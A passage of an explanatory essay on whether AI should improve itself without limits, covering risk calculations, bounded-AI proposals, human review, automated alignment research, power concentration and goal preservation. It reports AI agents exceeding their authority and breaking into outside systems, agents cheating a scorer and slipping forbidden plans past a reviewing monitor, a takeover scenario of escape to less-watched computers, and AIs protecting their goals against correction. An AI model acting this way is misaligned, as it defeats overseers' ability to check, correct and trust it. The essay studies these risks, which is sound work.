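The calculation also treats the thousandth year of a life as worth as much as the fortieth. Many people care less about benefits the further off they are, and Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years of life today, and 1,400 are worth only about 33. This lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97% to 44%. If life after success would also be twice as good, as Bostrom assumes, the figure rises to about 72%.

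Later years may also be worth less in themselves. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He tries a formula in which each additional year adds a little less value than the one before, using a parameter taken from health economics. The coin flip is a bad bet under this formula, but without discounting, the same bet is worth taking when the chance of dying is 40%. Most people would surely refuse that too, so the formula probably understates how cautious they are.

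On a more radical view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", someone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. Longer lives would then justify almost no risk, although better lives might. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unattractive today because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the year ahead of them, but weak evidence of how much anyone would value their 900th year.

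### Who bears the risk

Bostrom restricts the 2026 paper to people now alive and says so in its subtitle. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that leaving out future generations is strange for a philosopher whose earlier work emphasized them so heavily. He thinks it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then disown the recommendation. Bostrom does write that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he leaves the perspective that includes future generations for later work.

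The new paper does not refute the old one. Someone who gives future people even a small weight, and accepts anything like the 2003 numbers, should tolerate far less risk than the break-even level. It is fair to distrust those numbers, because they are speculation about other galaxies and would far outweigh the interests of everyone alive. But a person who rejects them can still care a great deal whether anyone is alive in 300 years, which the break-even calculation leaves out.

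The average also obscures a conflict between people alive today. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and cannot wait as long, so they should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He adds that anyone who gives priority to the worst-off has a reason to hurry. In the table above, a gain of 20 years justifies a 71% risk for an 80-year-old and a 25% risk for a 20-year-old, but the same launch would affect both.

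The comparison with surgery fails because a heart patient accepts a risk only to their own life, while a launch would put eight billion people at risk. Häggström wants the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept any real chance of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life.

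The calculation also doesn't account for how the deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that p could more generally stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then pass the test, since that is still an average of 42 years each. Hardly anyone would call that an acceptable policy. The calculation can show whether a launch raises average life expectancy, but that isn't enough to show that anyone may go ahead with it.

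Binder's model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that the acceptable level of risk depends on whose interests count. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. If so, the people who decide on a launch may be willing to run a higher risk than humanity should, even if they very much want to live.

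### From benefits to no limit

Even if the case for building advanced AI succeeds in spite of all this, it does not follow that improvement should be unlimited. Most of the benefits Clune lists are finite. Curing leukaemia, for example, requires only a certain level of capability. The exceptions are exploring the stars and his hope for "entirely new types of amazing things" that nobody can yet conceive of. Nobody knows in advance what level a given cure requires, so a fixed ceiling might turn out too low. That is a reason to raise the ceiling in steps as people learn more, rather than to have no ceiling.

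Bostrom's figures support the same conclusion. If life after success were ten times better, the highest risk worth taking would rise only from 97.1% to 99.7%, and he observes that 1,000-fold or 10,000-fold improvements would hardly change the best launch date. Almost all the value in his model comes from one gain, medicine that stops people from ageing, and nothing in the model depends on capability continuing to rise afterwards.

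Bostrom's practical advice is even harder to reconcile with an unlimited policy. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the first fully capable system exists, when researchers can test the real thing and get its help. In many of the cases he models, he therefore advises moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, people run safety tests during the pause, launch if the results are good and keep working if they are bad, which amounts to an approval requirement. Under a policy with no limits, the new system would already be building its successor while Bostrom wants people to be testing it. He warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less scrupulous developers or by hardening into a permanent ban.

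The break-even calculation also uses the wrong comparison for judging the unlimited policy. It compares superintelligence with L0, the years of life people can expect if superintelligence is never built, whereas defenders of the unlimited policy have to show that it beats the best limited one. If more modest AI could produce much of the same medicine, L0 would rise and the risk worth taking would fall. If unlimited AI would give people 1,400 years, for example, the highest acceptable risk is 50% when limited AI would give them 700 years, and 10% when it would give them 1,260. Bostrom similarly argues that it would be reasonable to wait much longer for superintelligence if specialised AI or ordinary research produced effective treatments for ageing.

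### Bounded alternatives

Several people have proposed forms of AI that might deliver the benefits but leave out something unlimited self-improvement would include. The proposals differ in what they leave out.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes what he calls comprehensive AI services. In a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described developers using each advance in AI to build a growing range of separate services. Over time, these would cover almost every task, including developing new services. *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence* gives the example of a program that translates better than any human and handles puns in hundreds of languages, but still only translates and has no goal of taking over the world.

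Drexler's proposal limits what kind of system is built, but not how far AI can improve. He expects AI to speed up AI research, perhaps explosively, so the process he describes is still RSI, and could be full RSI if nobody directs the work. In a later update to *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argues that agents which transform themselves have "no natural role" in this process, though he still regards them as a concern. If he is right, the benefits do not require a single AI that rewrites itself and pursues its own goals. His proposal does not settle whether they require RSI without a ceiling.

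Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, sets a stricter limit with what he calls tool AI. He would allow systems that are very capable, very general, or very autonomous, but would not let developers combine high levels of all three in one system. His rule would allow a program that designs drugs far better than any chemist, provided it did not also run its own projects across every field. An AI that could take over all of AI research would probably need all three, so Aguirre's rule would exclude full RSI, which Drexler's does not.

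Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants superintelligence in particular domains instead of a system that can "endlessly improve and run away with itself" (*Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, 2025). He defines humanist superintelligence as advanced AI designed to remain controllable, aligned and in the service of humanity. According to Briefly's *Microsoft creates a team to make 'humanist superintelligence'*, he expects it to help with medical diagnosis and treatment, clean energy and personal companions for learning and well-being. The first two overlap a good deal with Clune's list. Suleyman's statement that such AI must "forever" remain subordinate to people is a goal, not an explanation of what would keep an AI within its domain. Medicine draws on chemistry, statistics, programming and the planning of experiments, so an AI that could cure most diseases might not be narrow.

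### Whether bounded AI would be slower

Defenders of the unlimited policy can reply that bounded systems would take longer and that people would die in the meantime. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) describes Suleyman's plan as putting control first "at the expense of maximum capability", so accepting limits probably does mean giving something up.

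Bostrom's figures can be used to estimate how much risk would be worth accepting to avoid a delay. Suppose a bounded route leads to the same medicine one year later and carries no risk of its own. Because some people would die during that year, the unlimited route is better if its risk is below about 2.4%. If the bounded route takes ten years longer, that threshold rises to about 21%. These are large risks to accept, but they are far below 97%, and they already assume a 1,400-year life and give no weight to future people. By the 2003 paper's reasoning, avoiding one percentage point of risk would justify a delay of ten million years.

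Limiting self-improvement may also cause less delay than it first appears. Faster AI research can shorten the steps before a ten-year trial, but not the trial itself. Chen and colleagues found that self-training works poorly without outside signals. In medicine, those signals come largely from experiments and patients, and a bounded system could learn from them too.

### Whether it would stay bounded

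A harder objection to answer is that bounded AI would not stay bounded. A collection of services that can build new services could also build an agent that improves itself, if someone asked for one. Weston and Foerster, who want people involved at every step, expect success to end in a superintelligence "with ability to self-improve". Their approach gives people more chances to steer development, but it has no stopping point.

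Commercial pressure works in the same direction. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) treats Suleyman's announcement as a sign that Microsoft means to catch up in an expensive and crowded race. A company that gives up capability to keep control will be tempted to reclaim some of that capability whenever a rival pulls ahead. Each exception would probably look small, just as each step looks small when a laboratory drifts into full recursive self-improvement.

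If this reply is right, a promise to build only bounded systems is not enough, and someone would have to enforce the bound. But the reply is a poor argument for dropping the bound. If a bound fails after five years, it has still delayed unlimited self-improvement by five years, which leaves time for more safety research and perhaps for some of the cures to come into use. Trying the bound would leave people worse off only if the delay caused more deaths than the added safety prevented, or if the bound made them careless in the meantime.

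## Whether people could still understand and correct what happens

Limits on self-improvement mainly give people more time, which helps only if they can find and fix mistakes in AI systems. The main safety argument against full recursive self-improvement is that people would lose this ability during the process. AI would build new systems faster than anyone could review them, so a flaw in an early system might go unnoticed. The flawed system would help build the next one, and after some generations the systems might be too capable for people to correct, which could make the early mistake permanent.

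The argument depends on every one of these steps. If the early systems had no serious flaws, slow review would do no harm. If people could still repair the later systems, an unnoticed flaw might be very harmful, but it wouldn't be permanent.

### Why review falls behind

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large an automated research staff could be. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, and models generated about 500,000 tokens per run on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the daily work of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say this could be about ten times too high or too low. They also assume that AI as good as a human expert would cost about as much to run as today's models.

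Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. If 5,000 of them spent all their time reviewing, each would have to check the work of 4,000 automated researchers, or 400 at the low end of the estimate. The paper's 22 authors include Clune, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, so some of the people building these systems share the worry.

Reviewers don't have to read everything. They can check samples or use AI to pick out what matters, and a company can still require a person's signature before it builds each generation. But the signature may come to mean very little. Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, compares the approver to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk", and asks whether the judge will ever go against the label. If experienced judges defer to a simple system in familiar work, people will find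 it much harder to resist a superhuman AI that argues for an even more capable successor. Conitzer gives no figures on how often judges defer, but the pressure he describes is familiar. An approver who wants to refuse has to give a reason, and the AI can probably produce a better argument for approval.

Approvers may also get worse at the job. Chan and colleagues point out that people who take less part in AI research have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. An approval requirement that works well for the first few generations could therefore become a formality later, even if nobody changes the rule.

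### Flaws that testing misses

During 2026, AI agents exceeded their authority in several companies' tests, and some broke into outside systems. After examining incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had strong reasons to look for such problems, so this is good evidence that developers can miss serious flaws, even in models weaker than any that full recursive self-improvement would produce.

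The incidents also show that people can still correct what they find. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, but it has added tests for the behaviour. It can do this because its staff still decide how to train the next model. Under full recursive self-improvement, the model with the flaw would make many of those decisions.

In its June essay, Anthropic describes two possible outcomes of AI self-improvement. The models might be aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to stop if they found none. Or the rare misalignment in today's models might compound from one generation to the next, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lost control. The company adds that people may be unable to build the tools they would need to tell which was happening. Chan and colleagues also suggest that a misaligned system might deliberately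 "poison" its successor's development.

Testing systems one at a time may also miss problems that appear only in groups. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. An automated laboratory would consist of such teams.

### How far ahead AI might get

Whether people could correct the later systems depends on what those systems would be like. In October 2026, Conitzer attended an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, where his group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to start recursive self-improvement (RSI). The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to ensuring the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes, which he sorts into three levels.

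At the lowest level, recursive self-improvement produces a much stronger version of today's AI. It breaks into computers and proves theorems far more easily, but it affects the physical world only through existing connections. At the next level, AI acts freely in the physical world. It might run factories that make robots and use the robots to build more factories, but it still reasons in terms that people can understand. At the highest level, AI thinks about the world in terms that people cannot grasp. They would see the world changing without understanding what was happening.

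Even an AI that sincerely wanted people's opinions could not get useful ones at this highest level. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog that has never been abroad whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it would rather have dinner or go to the park first, but this hardly helps with the choice of country. Even after the move, the dog has little idea what happened and no idea what the other options were. The owner may have chosen very well, but if not, the dog could not identify the mistake, let alone correct it.

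Conitzer is not sure that human intelligence is universal, meaning that people can eventually understand anything, even if slowly. Some people reject the comparison on that ground. He imagines aliens with a poor intuition for ordinary mechanics, who might predict the result of every experiment correctly and still never think of the wheel. People may be in a similar position with quantum physics, able to calculate what will happen without seeing everything it makes possible. Even if human intelligence is universal, that would not help much under fast RSI. If people needed ten years to understand a system that replaced itself within a month, they would always be studying an obsolete version.

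The three levels call for different preparations. Better cybersecurity would help a great deal against a stronger version of today's AI, somewhat less against AI with its own factories, and perhaps not at all against AI whose plans nobody can follow. Conitzer reads Anthropic's essay as not expecting anything as strange as the highest level, but he does not know how anyone would argue that recursive self-improvement would stop short of it. The claim that later systems would be beyond correction therefore has less evidence for or against it than any other step in the argument.

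### Letting AI do the alignment research

Defenders of RSI can reply that AI will also speed up alignment research, the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value. Safety work might keep up if it ran at machine speed too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which introduced the experiment on weak supervisors and strong models, examined whether models could help align themselves. In August, a second study tested this on a wider range of problems.

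Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of AI agents try to repair ten known faults in small, openly available models. The faults included deception, where a model under pressure states something false despite having the correct information, and sycophancy, where it agrees with a user's mistaken belief.

Each team had five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's code and scores before trying again. A run lasted up to 48 hours. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model or using test data, and another AI read the agents' code to enforce this.

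On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests, which made training for a single test useless. A method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on one test and none on another would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 45%. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

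The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In nearly all cases, the improvement held when another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing a method. Their 30 proposals covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary.

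The comparison is unfair to the human researchers, who could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so a company can afford far more attempts by agents. The agents also did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than when they chose their own, so they may not need much human direction on problems of this kind.

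In the part of the study closest to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to repair a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. The result is impressive, but the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

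Monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a higher score. In others, agents wrote training data in the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from the cheating that the monitors caught. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an AI more intent on high scores might tamper with the scoring itself.

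They also doubt that alignment research would always keep pace with capability research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. Some faults may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, so experiments on them would take much longer. Capability research usually gets quicker feedback, so alignment could fall behind even if AI did both.

### Errors that nobody can check

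The study had a test for each of its ten faults, but much of alignment research has no such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. Under the plan, people and AI together estimate the probability that the new system is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, they deploy the system, and it helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be confident but badly wrong, even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming.

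The estimate rests on judgements that nobody can check well. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful AI the means to do great harm and see whether it does any. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the real system. Scientists often get such judgements wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after decisive experiments and Einstein's theory. They had time to correct their mistake, but a company that overestimates the safety of its AI may find out only after deploying it.

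Automation could make these errors harder to spot. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones people overlook. AI also makes mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. For example, an AI setting up a test for scheming might give a file a name that reveals the test to the model being tested.

Combining evidence from many studies is also difficult, because the studies can share errors. Suppose ten studies each have a one-in-three chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, all ten will clear it about once in 59,000 cases (3^10). Now suppose there is also a one-in-20 chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, which would lead them all to clear the system. The chance that all ten are wrong rises to about one in 20, although each study's own chance of error rises only slightly. These numbers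 are only an illustration, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated studies to share more errors than human ones, because copies of the same model had the same training.

People who do alignment research without AI also have to make judgements they cannot check, so part of this objection applies to building superintelligence by any method. Automating the research might still work. Researchers could train AI on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't, or break a hard judgement into parts that people can assess. Bowkis and colleagues consider both approaches promising but unsolved. Chen, Wen and Kirchner accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

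Conitzer thinks that fully automating alignment research is a contradiction in terms, because creating the AI that does the research would itself be alignment work, and the last that people did. If that AI had the wrong goals, people would no longer be involved in finding the mistake. He allows a possible exception if AI could simulate people faithfully and so keep consulting them, but nobody can do this today. If recursive self-improvement goes ahead anyway, he would rather have automated alignment research than not, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

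This objection applies to full automation. If people review each generation and can reject it, they have more than one chance to notice a mistake, as long as their review can still catch one. Automated alignment research is therefore a better argument for recursive self-improvement with human approval between generations than for self-improvement without limits.

### Whether disaster is nearly certain

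Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned about superintelligence, go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) interprets their claim as being that superintelligence built with current techniques would cause a catastrophe for civilisation. It breaks the claim into four parts that must all be true. One is that the first lethal failure is final, because people cannot learn from their own extinction and a misaligned AI would hide its goals until people had already lost control.

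In the book's story of an AI takeover, as Conitzer describes it, the AI's thoughts come to differ from human ones in content as well as wording. Safeguards that look for dangerous thoughts then fail to detect them, even if the AI is not trying to fool the safeguards.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objects that arguments that AI could cause human extinction contain nothing testable. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which compares his premises with Yudkowsky's, notes that Yudkowsky describes a specific, testable scenario. In it, an AI that understands its surroundings and can find security flaws reaches the internet, moves to computers with less oversight and improves itself there until it can kill everyone.

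The 2026 incidents resemble the beginning of this scenario, since some agents gained unauthorised access to the internet. But people found out while they could still respond, which counts against the idea that there would be no usable warning. Bowkis and colleagues add that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' intentions appear in their written reasoning or their behaviour is obviously deceptive. Those who agree with Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a more capable AI would show neither sign. These warnings are useful evidence about current models, but nobody knows how long such warnings will continue.

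Other critics dispute the idea of a sudden leap. Luuk cites the philosopher David Thorstad, among others, who argues that the case for an intelligence explosion often rests on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth. If progress were slower, people would have more chances to notice a serious but non-lethal failure and learn from it.

A claim with four necessary parts is also less likely than any one of them. If each part had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole claim would have a 41% chance (0.8^4). Someone with those estimates should reject the book's title but would still have reason to worry. Luuk also notes that several authors think people often misread arguments about catastrophic risk as describing a single chain of events, when there are many separate paths to catastrophe. If so, doubts about one path do little to rule out the others. The case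 against unlimited RSI does not depend on near-certainty of extinction, which would require much more evidence than anyone has.

### Obedient AI and concentrated power

Even if alignment succeeds and every AI system does exactly what its owner wants, it would matter a great deal who the owner was. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can think and act far more effectively than everyone else. A state that used an intelligence explosion to improve its military might turn a modest lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberattacks. Its rivals might see this coming and threaten it, or attack first. People with secret access to the best systems could also use them to persuade key decision-makers.

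In the longer run, automation could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. A government today depends on officials and soldiers who may refuse an order, whereas an obedient AI would carry it out. People who lost power this way might understand what had gone wrong but be unable to correct it.

Chan and colleagues stress that none of this is certain. AI could surpass humans in a few fields long before it did so generally, which would give societies time to respond. If the technology spread quickly, that could also help preserve the existing checks, and some advances might favour defence. But spreading powerful AI widely is also dangerous, because people can cause some kinds of harm much faster than others can counter them. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and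 give it to one person at a time.

### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, cultures and states serve human interests for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems cannot run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people in this way.

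In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of the economy, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI did the work, much of that income would disappear unless governments redistributed wealth on an unprecedented scale, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Likewise, a state that got its tax revenue from AI profits would have less reason to keep its citizens represented. This could happen without any AI rebelling, because companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't.

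People might not notice at first that they were losing influence, because they could be getting richer. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, living standards rise while people decide less and less of what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable. One failing system would also make it harder to repair the others. For example, a government might try to protect human jobs, but companies that profited from AI could use their wealth to influence the government. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

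The argument does not assume RSI, and ordinary progress in AI could have the same effect. It still counts against unlimited RSI, because RSI could make AI better and cheaper than human labour sooner, and in more kinds of work at once.

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds the scenario implausible as it stands in *Why do we need social singularity?* because it includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In history, people have also organised and pushed back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a technology to something that opens a door, which people then decide whether to go through. He thinks a society that slid towards catastrophe without serious opposition would be very unusual. He still expects that the mere anticipation of superhuman AI could cause major social conflict, perhaps before any such system exists.

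Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, but Kulveit and colleagues explain why their resistance might fail. A strike does very little to an employer who has already replaced the workers. Resistance therefore has the best chance while AI still depends on people. Slow progress might leave decades for resistance, but unlimited self-improvement could leave much less time.

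## What would carry over from one generation to the next

People would have less to fear from losing influence to AI systems if those systems kept working for human ends. That depends on what each generation passes on to the next, which could be the AI's goals, human values and institutions, or human beings themselves. Any of these can last without the others. An AI could pursue exactly the goals its first builders gave it in a world with no people left. People could live on in comfort while AI replaced their laws, schools and customs with others they had no part in making.

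### Why an AI would keep its goals

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave an early and influential argument that AI systems would protect their own goals. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro (2009) imagines an AI that loves books. An arsonist suggests that it adopt the goal of burning them. If it agreed, it would burn books from then on, which is about the worst outcome by its current goals. It therefore has a reason to refuse, and for the same reason it would try to pass its goals on to any successor it builds. A more capable system with the same goals would advance the first AI's goals much further, while one with different goals might undo everything.

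Omohundro lists three exceptions. An AI's goal could refer to the goal itself, for example if the AI scored points for as long as its stored goal was set to zero. A goal could take up so much memory that deleting the unused parts would be worthwhile. An AI in a conflict might also deter attacks by giving itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that would leave it worse off, and showing this to its rivals. Omohundro treats all three as oddities, but the desire for revenge could still matter if several AI systems competed, since an AI that added it could become much more dangerous while keeping nearly all its goals.

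The argument describes a tendency that could be counteracted. The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, uses "drives" for tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The argument also assumes an AI with clear goals that it can copy. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to work out what their goals were and write them down as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. Today's systems get whatever goals they have from training, and those goals are spread across billions of parameters, so an AI could be unable to find its goals even if it had every reason to preserve them.

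Even an AI that can find its goals may fail to pass them on. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the intelligence explosion, Chalmers (2010) describes a crisis in which an AI can save the world only by building a powerful successor at once, with no time to get the successor's values right. Building a mind can also have unforeseen consequences. Even a subtle error in values could be dangerous. Chalmers points out that if a very powerful AI values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence, people cannot expect to survive in the long run.

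### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

An AI could seek certainty about its successor by requiring a mathematical proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this approach in a 2013 paper on what they called tiling agents. A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it in itself or in its successors, so the property repeats across generations like tiles across a floor.

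Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a smarter successor that would follow the same rule with the same axioms. This looks like an easy case, but it runs into trouble:

1. The first AI cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because it cannot predict what a smarter system will do. It needs a general argument.
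2. It knows that the successor will act only when the axioms prove the action safe. To approve the successor, it has to get from "the axioms prove that this action is safe" to "this action is safe".
3. To do that for every possible action, it would have to prove, from the axioms, that whatever the axioms prove about safety is true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, blocks this. If a set of axioms proves "if these axioms prove P, then P is true", the axioms already prove P.
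5. Let P be the claim that some disastrous action is safe. If the first AI could prove the general statement in step 3, it could also prove P, and its rule would let it take the disastrous action.

The AI could avoid the obstacle by giving its successor weaker axioms, since it could use its own stronger axioms to prove the weaker ones reliable. But the successor would have to do the same with its own successor, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

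Real AI systems, like people, act without waiting for proofs. The researcher Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem is not an obstacle for agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents could trust their successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to show this for some simple cases. They say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance to change the other agent, it would not prefer to do so.

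Many ways of making decisions fail this test even when the goal stays the same. Suppose a being that predicts people perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks for $10. On tails, it pays $100, but only to someone who would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay on heads gains $45 on average (half of $100, minus half of $10). Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation will refuse. Before the toss, that agent would therefore want to rewrite itself to pay on heads, or build a successor that would, even though its goal of getting money has not changed.

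Demski and colleagues study agents that instead do whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance. In their simplest result, an agent that chooses one complete plan for every possible situation never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that the outcome depends only on how it behaves and not on how it is built. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything at the start has no later decisions left to trust, and because nobody could build a powerful AI that planned everything in one enormous calculation.

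Demski and colleagues' other main result covers a more realistic agent that makes each decision when it arises. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, and get $5 instead of $10. The proof works only if the agent never faces problems like this, an assumption that Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". They then try narrower assumptions. They present all the results as sketches.

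A complete theory of this kind would be a real advance, but it would cover only motives. An AI with no wish to change its successor's goals could still change them by mistake. It could also faithfully pass on goals that were wrong from the start.

### Fifty generations

Without a proof that goals will carry over, each generation keeps the goals of the one before only with some probability. Suppose that probability is 0.99 at every step and the steps are independent. The chance that 50 generations in a row keep the goals is then 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 0.61. If each system replaced itself within a month, 50 generations would take a little over four years at most.

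| Chance that one generation keeps the goals | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | under 1% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the table shows only how small risks add up. If the chance of keeping the goals is the same at every step and below 1, the chance that the original goals survive falls towards zero as the chain gets longer. At 0.999 per step, a limit of 50 generations would probably preserve the original goals, but an endless chain would not.

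Defenders of unlimited self-improvement can reply that better AI would also be better at passing on its goals, which could be enough to preserve them. If the risk of losing the goals is 1% at the first step and halves at every step after that, they have about a 98% chance of lasting forever. But the task may also become harder, because each generation has to align a more capable system than the last one did. If the difficulty grows as fast as the skill, the risk stays at 1% at every step.

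The steps may not be independent either. Suppose every generation uses the same method to pass on its goals, and there is a 1% chance that the method is flawed. If a sound method never fails, the chance that 50 generations keep the goals is still 99%. But dependence can also make failure more likely. A slightly misaligned system might do a slightly worse job of aligning its successor, and Anthropic imagines that rare faults could grow this way.

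Correcting errors between generations improves these figures considerably. Suppose people test each successor before it builds anything, catch nine in ten of those that have lost the goals, and have them rebuilt. A success rate of 0.99 per generation then becomes about 0.999, and the chance that the goals last 50 generations rises from 61% to 95%. If people catch only half, the chance rises to 78%.

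Repairing a fault after it occurs can help even more. In the table, the first failure is permanent. Suppose each step still has a 1% risk, but people have a 50% chance of repairing any existing fault before the next generation. The chance that a given generation has the wrong goals then levels off at about 2% (0.01/0.51), however long the chain becomes.

This calculation assumes that a faulty system is as easy to repair in the 40th generation as in the second. Omohundro's argument gives a reason to doubt that. An AI with the wrong goals has as much reason to protect them as an AI with the right ones, and a more capable AI would be better at protecting them. Correction is therefore most valuable in the early generations, while people can still understand the systems and overrule them.

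### Whether AIs would decline to improve themselves

If successors are this hard to align, an AI might have reason not to build one. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that the usual reasons for people to fear more capable AI also apply to an AI. He uses "fear" and "want" as metaphors, and his argument requires only that AIs act as if they had goals.

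Salib argues that an AI's successor might compete with it even if the AI copies its own goal into the successor. Suppose the AI's goal is to make paper clips, and the goal counts only the clips that the AI makes itself. A successor with the same goal would count only its own clips, so the first AI would have built a more capable competitor for the same steel. Salib thinks most goals would be like this, because a training process that rewarded an AI whenever anyone made a paper clip would not teach it much.

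Both systems could share a single goal that counted every clip, but an AI may not have the goal it was trained for. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI learned to open locked chests in a virtual world, using one key for each chest. It scored points only for opening chests. During training, there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The AI had learned to value the keys themselves, so when the researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before it opened the last chest.

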